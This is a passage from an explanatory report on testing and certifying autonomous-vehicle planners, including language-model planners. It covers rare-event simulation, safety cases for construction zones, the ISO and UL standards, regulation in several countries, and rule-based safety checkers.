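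The estimated crash rate depends directly on the assumed frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the traffic model assumes, the true crash rate in the cut-in example is three in a million, and more simulated drives will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the simulator's vehicle physics also makes a cut-in half as likely to end in a crash as it is on the road, the estimate will be six times too low. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines risk as the probability of a dangerous outcome under a stated distribution of traffic, so anyone who disputes that distribution can also dispute the risk estimate.

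Researchers can use real crashes to calibrate how often simulated drivers make errors. In the October 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, simulated drivers sometimes overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjust the rates of different human errors until the simulated mix of crash types resembles the real one. This compensates for one weakness of ordinary traffic recordings, which contain hardly any crashes. The adjustment assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors. Liu and colleagues say this holds only for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment in limited steps.

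Calibration does not add events that the traffic model leaves out. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather, roadworks or temporary signs, so their test would never have produced a flooded road, a "ramp closed" sign or a police officer's gesture. Language models are supposed to help in these situations, so a low crash rate in such a test would be weak evidence that they do.

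A similar problem arises when the altered traffic rarely creates the situations in which the tested planner is weak. Liu and colleagues choose dangerous manoeuvres by estimating how likely a human-like driver would be to crash. There is no particular reason to expect manoeuvres that trouble human drivers to bring out errors like Alpamayo 1.5's imaginary speed bumps. The estimated crash rate would still be correct on average, as long as the altered traffic could produce every situation in which the planner might crash. But it could take very many drives before a crash caused by such an error appeared, and the results would look reassuring until then.

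Liu and colleagues also propose a separate test of basic skills, similar to a driving test. It varies conditions such as the distance and speed of a cut-in, and samples the harder cases more densely. To limit the number of runs, they assume that a planner that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. This is plausible for small changes in distance, but less so for small changes to a scene's layout, such as the missing cones that made PlanT 2.0 fail in Fail2Drive.

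Other methods look for crashes without measuring how often they would happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists several, including optimising road users' behaviour until they cause a collision and having a language model generate the collision paths. The paper recommends real crash data as a guide to what is realistic. A realistic crash helps engineers fix the planner, but it can't be used to estimate the crash rate unless the probability of the scene is known.

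### Evidence after a software update

All these calculations assume that the same planner drove every run. Strictly speaking, an update creates a new planner with no record. If the old version drove 290 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 10 million, also without a death, the new version's own record is consistent with a rate of up to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about thirty times the human rate. Combining the two records gives a much lower upper limit, but this assumes that the update did not make the planner less safe.

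Waiting for a new driving record after each software update is not practical. If a company updated its software every month, its fleet would have to average 105 mph day and night to cover 294 million miles between updates, assuming it had 3,871 cars, the number in Waymo's construction-zone recall. Kalra and Paddock noted earlier that verifying a change in performance would take many millions of miles.

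Evidence from an old version can still count if engineers can put an upper limit on how much the new version's behavior differs. If both versions drive the same simulated routes in the same traffic, the new version's crash rate can exceed the old one's by at most the share of drives in which they behave differently. Engineers can then concentrate on those drives.

This comparison is weak proof of safety, however. Three million one-mile drives without any difference would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that differences occur at most once per million miles. If every difference led to a death, differences at that rate would add 100 deaths per 100 million miles, about a hundred times the human rate. That outcome is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires evidence about what the differences are as well as how rare they are.

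How much of the old driving record remains relevant after a software change depends on the type of change. A hand-written rule to stop at water of unknown depth affects only drives in which the software reports water, so most of the old record remains relevant. Retraining a language model to recognise floods changes weights that the model also uses on dry roads. Even a carefully measured property may change from one version to the next. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, responds more strongly to changes in its written reasoning than Alpamayo-R1 did. The same problem arises whenever a planner relies on another company's language model and that company changes it.

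Accelerated tests are especially useful after an update because they need few enough drives to be repeated. Feng and colleagues reused the same adversarial traffic, without retraining it, to test a second driving model, and still needed only about a thousandth of the usual number of drives. But repeated testing also gives a bad planner more chances to pass. If a company tries 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will complete 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If the company reuses the same 3,000 scenarios, engineers can also fix each failure they find there without making the planner safer in other scenarios.

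## What a credible safety case would contain

Test runs without failures are evidence only for the version, roads and kinds of situation tested. Before a company can conclude from them that its car is safe enough to sell, it has to explain why the tests are relevant, what they leave out and why it accepts the remaining risk. A safety case is that explanation in writing, made up of claims about the car, evidence such as test results, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims.

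Engineers usually arrange a safety case as a tree. The claim at the top might be that the car is acceptably safe without a driver on the streets and freeways of Phoenix in dry weather. Narrower claims below it together imply the top one, and the tree keeps branching until each claim rests on evidence a person can check. A reviewer looks for weak evidence and for ways the lower claims could all be true while the claim above them is false. For example, a planner could recognise cones and never hit an object, yet still drive between two cones into a closed lane.

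### One branch: a closed construction zone

Thirteen Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones or closed lanes in April and May 2026, so a credible safety case for a driverless car needs a branch on construction zones and lane closures. That branch could claim that the car does not enter any area that signs, cones, barriers or workers have closed, hits nothing on the way past, and, if it finds no open route, stops where it does not obstruct traffic or emergency vehicles. A claim that the car "passes a closed construction zone safely" is too vague to test.

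The claim also needs a maximum failure rate. Suppose the car meets a closure every 500 miles, and the company can justify one entry into a closed area per 10 million miles. The car meets 20,000 closures in that distance, so it may fail at most once in 20,000. Showing this directly would take about 60,000 clean runs. The lower claims could look like this:

| Lower claim | Tests that would support it |
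|---|---|
| The car recognises the closure early enough | real and staged closures by day, at night and in rain, some with missing cones or fallen signs |
| Once it has recognised the closure, the planner chooses an open lane or stops | closed-loop runs on layouts new to the developers, some with a second hazard nearby |
| The path carries out that choice | a comparison of choice and path in every run |
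| The plan arrives in time | timing on the car's own computer under full load |
| If any of this fails, a fallback keeps the car out | runs in which engineers cause the failure on purpose |
| The tested closures resemble real ones | counts of closure types from road agencies and the fleet, and reports of every wrong entry |

How far away counts as "early enough" depends on the car's speed, braking and delay. A car at 65 mph (29 m/s) that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 29²/(2 × 3), or 140 metres, to stop. If half a second passes between the camera image and the braking, the car must detect the closure from 155 metres away. If the delay were the 2.51 seconds that SteerVLA takes per decision, that distance would be 213 metres. A slow planner therefore makes the perception claim harder to meet, so engineers can't test planning speed and perception separately and add up the results.

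Waymo's filing lists two causes, unrecognised zones and wrong priorities. A test on nuPlan could have revealed only the second, because nuPlan gives the planner correct object positions. interPlan's ten construction sites support only the claim about the planner's choice, and the support is weak. Fail2Drive is evidence against that claim, because PlanT 2.0 failed once the cones were gone.

For closures of a kind that nobody tested, a developer would argue that the language model's general knowledge is enough.

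### ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation. The standard calls this a functional insufficiency. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. Under ISO 21448, developers identify conditions that can trigger these hazards, such as low sun, and test the car in them. They also search for hazardous scenarios they did not yet know about, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

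NHTSA also used the term "functional insufficiency" in a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, and it applied the term to this behavior instead of treating it as a rare edge case. A company might try to accept a rare edge case as part of the remaining risk, but it is expected to correct a functional insufficiency.

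The method works best when engineers can reason from a design to its weaknesses. For example, they know that low sun blinds a camera. But nobody could have predicted from Alpamayo 1.5's design that it would report speed bumps on an empty simulated street, or from SimLingo's design which routes it would drive worse when it wrote text.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American organisation UL, covers the safety case itself. It requires claims, arguments and evidence, lists many topics the case must address, and calls for an assessment by someone independent of the developers. It does not prescribe a particular road test or set a pass mark. A developer could therefore offer a planner's fluent explanations as evidence that it understands construction zones, and the assessor would have to know why that evidence is weak.

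ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the safety requirements for an AI component, its training and test data, and its monitoring after release. The part on data is hard to apply to a language-model planner. A carmaker can document the driving clips it recorded, but if it bought the language model, it may have no access to the web pages and pictures the model was trained on, which are the supposed source of the model's general knowledge.

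All three documents are deliberately general. None requires developers to test whether the language model's written reasoning controls the planned path, or to compare the model with a baseline. Developers can include both checks in a safety case that follows the standards, but they don't have to.

### Current rules and who does the testing

| Rules | Status | Testing or assessment from outside the company |
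|---|---|---|
| China, GB 44721-2026 | in force from 1 July 2027 | yes, tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | adopted on 24 June 2026 | yes, approval by a public authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | adopted on 24 June 2026 | allows confirmatory track tests; each country decides how to certify cars |
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | in force, with a limit on numbers | yes, approval by a public authority |
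| United States, federal rules | performance requirements in preparation | none before sale; manufacturers certify their own cars |

China's standard is the most explicit about outside tests. It covers Level 3, at which the car drives itself but a person has to take over on request, and Level 4. The industry ministry's announcement, in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes three checks. Inspectors first examine how the company manages safety, then whether the car's safety file is complete and robust. Independent testing bodies then confirm what the car can do.

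The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and it must not pose an unreasonable risk to anyone. This standard is higher than the average human driver in Waymo's crash comparison, and it is harder to measure because police records don't separate the miles people drove attentively. The comparison is easier in a single scenario. For example, an attentive driver would hardly ever drive past a "ramp closed" sign into a construction zone.

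The ministry also highlights a uniform set of standard test scenarios. In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, a drafter of the standard told Tang (2026) that one of them involves electric bicycles. Every company faces the same tests, but developers who know the scenarios in advance can prepare for them.

The closest thing to a rule for language-model planners is also Chinese. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide written with the help of language models, lists six drafts on AI in vehicles that a national committee published on 10 November 2026. One covers tests of end-to-end driving systems. Comments are open until 10 December, and the final documents would be non-mandatory guidance.

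According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the UN rules include a safety case, requirements for safety management and the testing environment, and monitoring after release. Japan's representative explained that the nearly complete drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach leaves room for new kinds of planner, but each authority must decide how much evidence is enough.

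A June 2026 proposal to amend the technical regulation would have manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For AlpaSim, those limits would include its 4-metre range around the recorded path. The proposal also covers describing how the car responds to failures, such as through fallback operation or backup systems of a different design, but a description alone would not show that the fallback works.

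The United States voted for the UN rules but does not yet have federal performance requirements for automated driving. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on them. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill introduced in February, addresses the agency's authority over automated vehicles. Its central requirement, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, is a safety case that manufacturers make available to regulators. Smart Cities Dive reported that manufacturers could certify their own safety cases under the draft Congress discussed in January. Such a safety case would let regulators see the company's argument, but nobody outside the company would have to test that argument before sale.

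In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and relies heavily on traffic scenarios to assess them. The small-series scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to the Commission's text on Europalov. In March 2026 the Commission lifted this limit for automated valet parking. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) describes the change as a step from pilot projects to large-scale use.

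### Requirements specific to language-model planners

A company with enough direct evidence can show that its car is safe without explaining why. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, for example, is evidence of safety regardless of the software that produced it. But for situations that are too rare to count or that nobody has listed, the company can only argue from how the planner works. If it relies on a language model's general knowledge, it has to show that this knowledge improves the driving, and does so quickly enough for the car to respond.

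A safety case should include test scenarios that developers have not seen, because they could prepare for the known types in interPlan and Bench2Drive. An outside body would need to withhold whole types of situation, since handling closures marked with cones on new streets is little evidence that a planner can handle closures without cones. It would also have to limit the number of attempts and replace scenarios once developers have learned what went wrong in them.

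This fits poorly with American law. NHTSA notes that a federal safety standard must be objective, and that its test procedures must let a manufacturer confirm that a vehicle complies. A compromise would be to publish the pass mark and the broad conditions, such as speeds and weather, but keep the particular scenes secret. A manufacturer could still object that it had no way to check its car against an unknown kind of closure.

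The comparison should include a rule-based planner that can make the same manoeuvres as the language-model planner. Otherwise the language-model planner may score higher only because it has more manoeuvres available, as may have happened when PlanAgent outperformed PDM-Closed. In the construction-zone branch, the rule-based planner would need to be capable of merging early, crossing a line when a worker directs it to, and stopping.

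Developers should also report results with an ordinary network in the language model's place, as Chen and colleagues did for AsyncDriver. If the model writes out its reasoning, they should also test it with the text switched off. If the car handles the hidden closures equally well without the language model, developers can't cite the model's general knowledge in the safety case. They might then do better to leave the model out, which would also make some of the other tests unnecessary.

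Planning time has to be measured on the car's own hardware, and an average is not enough because it can hide rare delays. At ten plans a second, a planner makes 36,000 plans an hour, so if one in 10,000 is late, 3.6 are late every hour. Delays may also cluster in difficult scenes. Generating text made LAD several times slower, so a planner that generates more text in complicated scenes will be slowest where it has the least time. The test should therefore report the slowest plans in these scenes and what the car did while waiting for them.

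The fallback needs its own tests, because a good planner may rarely trigger it in tests of the whole system, leaving its weaknesses hidden. Engineers should start these tests with the car where a failing planner would leave it. With a planner as indecisive as the 2024 hybrid, that could be halfway round an obstacle. If the fallback includes a remote employee, some tests should use a slow connection or none.

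A planner's written reasoning should not count as evidence until the developers have tested how changing the text affects the path. Alpamayo 1.5's text often disagreed with its path, and ORION's text agreed with its driving, but the meaning of the text did not control the path. A suitable test would change the stated decision and check that the path changes to match, then paraphrase the text and check that the path stays the same. If the planner passes, errors in its text can affect the driving, so the safety case would also need a measured error rate for the text.

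Every change to the model calls for new tests, even if the change is meant to affect only one ability. The same applies to the prompt and the software that reads the model's answer, both of which caused trouble in *Patronus*. A carmaker that uses another company's language model would need a contract that keeps the tested version unchanged. China already has a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, but a controlled update process doesn't show that the new version drives as well as the old one.

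### Are these demands too strict?

A human driver gets a licence after a short test on public roads. Nobody asks learners for a safety case, hides whole types of situation from them, or checks whether their stated reasons caused their steering. Conventional planners don't face all these demands either. Strict requirements also do harm if they delay a good planner. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark. A rule keeping them off the road until their developers had answered every question about rare situations could have prevented that benefit.

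The comparison with learners leaves out what examiners already know about people, since generations of drivers have passed similar tests and their crash rates are on record. Someone who stops for a person on a crossing will almost certainly also recognise a person walking along the lane. SimLingo's good base score on Fail2Drive gave no similar assurance that it would handle variations on the situations it had been tested in. Unlike a learner's mistakes, a planner's are also shared by every car in its fleet.

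Most of these requirements, including hidden scenarios, deadlines, a tested fallback and retesting, make sense for any learned planner. The tests that remove the language model or change its text are needed only if the company bases its argument on the model's general knowledge or written reasoning. A company that can directly show a low failure rate on the roads where its cars will drive could omit both tests.

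The harm caused by delay is a better objection. Authorities can reduce delay by asking for less evidence when fewer people are exposed to the risk. NHTSA plans something similar for cars that need an exemption from existing safety standards. A company may start with a small, low-speed service and receive wider permission as the technology develops. The EU's cap of 1,500 registrations also limits the harm a bad planner could do. But a small fleet will meet few rare situations, so a good record in the first stage is weak evidence that the planner is ready for the next.

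### Can a rule-based checker carry the argument?

An alternative is to leave the language model unexplained and add a small rule-based program after it, meant to reject every dangerous path. Waymo's cars have a separate safety layer, and PlanAgent's simulate-and-score check was a simple version of the same idea. Engineers can read such a program line by line, and it stays the same when the language model changes.

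A basic rule is that the car must always be able to stop within the free distance ahead. With speed v, reaction time t, braking b and free distance d, the checker accepts a path only if

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ d

At 10 m/s, with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 13.3 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that a car following this rule will not hit a stationary object if the brakes work as assumed and d is correct.

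The checker also seems to greatly reduce the testing needed. In the construction-zone example, the car is allowed to fail at most once in 20,000 closures. The system meets that limit if the planner fails once in 200 closures and the checker misses one in 100 of those failures. Showing the two rates separately takes about 600 and 300 clean runs, instead of 60,000 for the whole system.

But this assumes that the checker catches the planner's mistakes as reliably in real closures as it did in its own test. If both receive the same list of objects and the list omits the cones, the planner drives into the closed lane and the checker does not flag the error. If half of the planner's failures have this cause, the system fails about once in 400 closures, fifty times the limit. Even if only 1 per cent of them do, the failure rate doubles.

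Separate sensors help with some of these failures. A checker that uses lidar or radar to detect any solid surface, without identifying it, could have stopped a car before Fail2Drive's wall with a photograph of a road on it. It might not have stopped the seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area, because they drove between the cones, where the road may have been physically clear. To reject that path, a checker has to get the closure from a road agency's data or recognise that a row of cones closes a lane. Recognising the closure takes some of the understanding that the language model was supposed to provide, so the checker can make similar mistakes.

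When a path is rejected, the car also needs a safe alternative. Stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash, and a car that stops at an emergency scene may block an ambulance. The goal in China's standard is for a Level 4 car to stop in a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, so something other than the failed planner must find such an area and a way to reach it.

A strict checker can also remove the benefit of a language model. If it forbids driving in the oncoming lane, the car will wait behind two crashed cars even if the planner interprets the scene correctly. If it makes an exception for blocked lanes, it has to distinguish a crash from a queue at a red light, so safety again depends on recognising the scene correctly.

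A checker with its own sensors can therefore support the limited claim that the car will not drive into solid objects for which it could have stopped. To support the claim about closed lanes, developers would have to measure how many of the planner's actual failures the checker catches. If the planner fails in one of every 200 closures, collecting 300 failures takes 60,000 runs, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. Engineers can save time by provoking failures, but feeding the checker bad paths while its object list is correct would test it only on the mistakes it is best at catching. Some runs must also remove the cones from that list.
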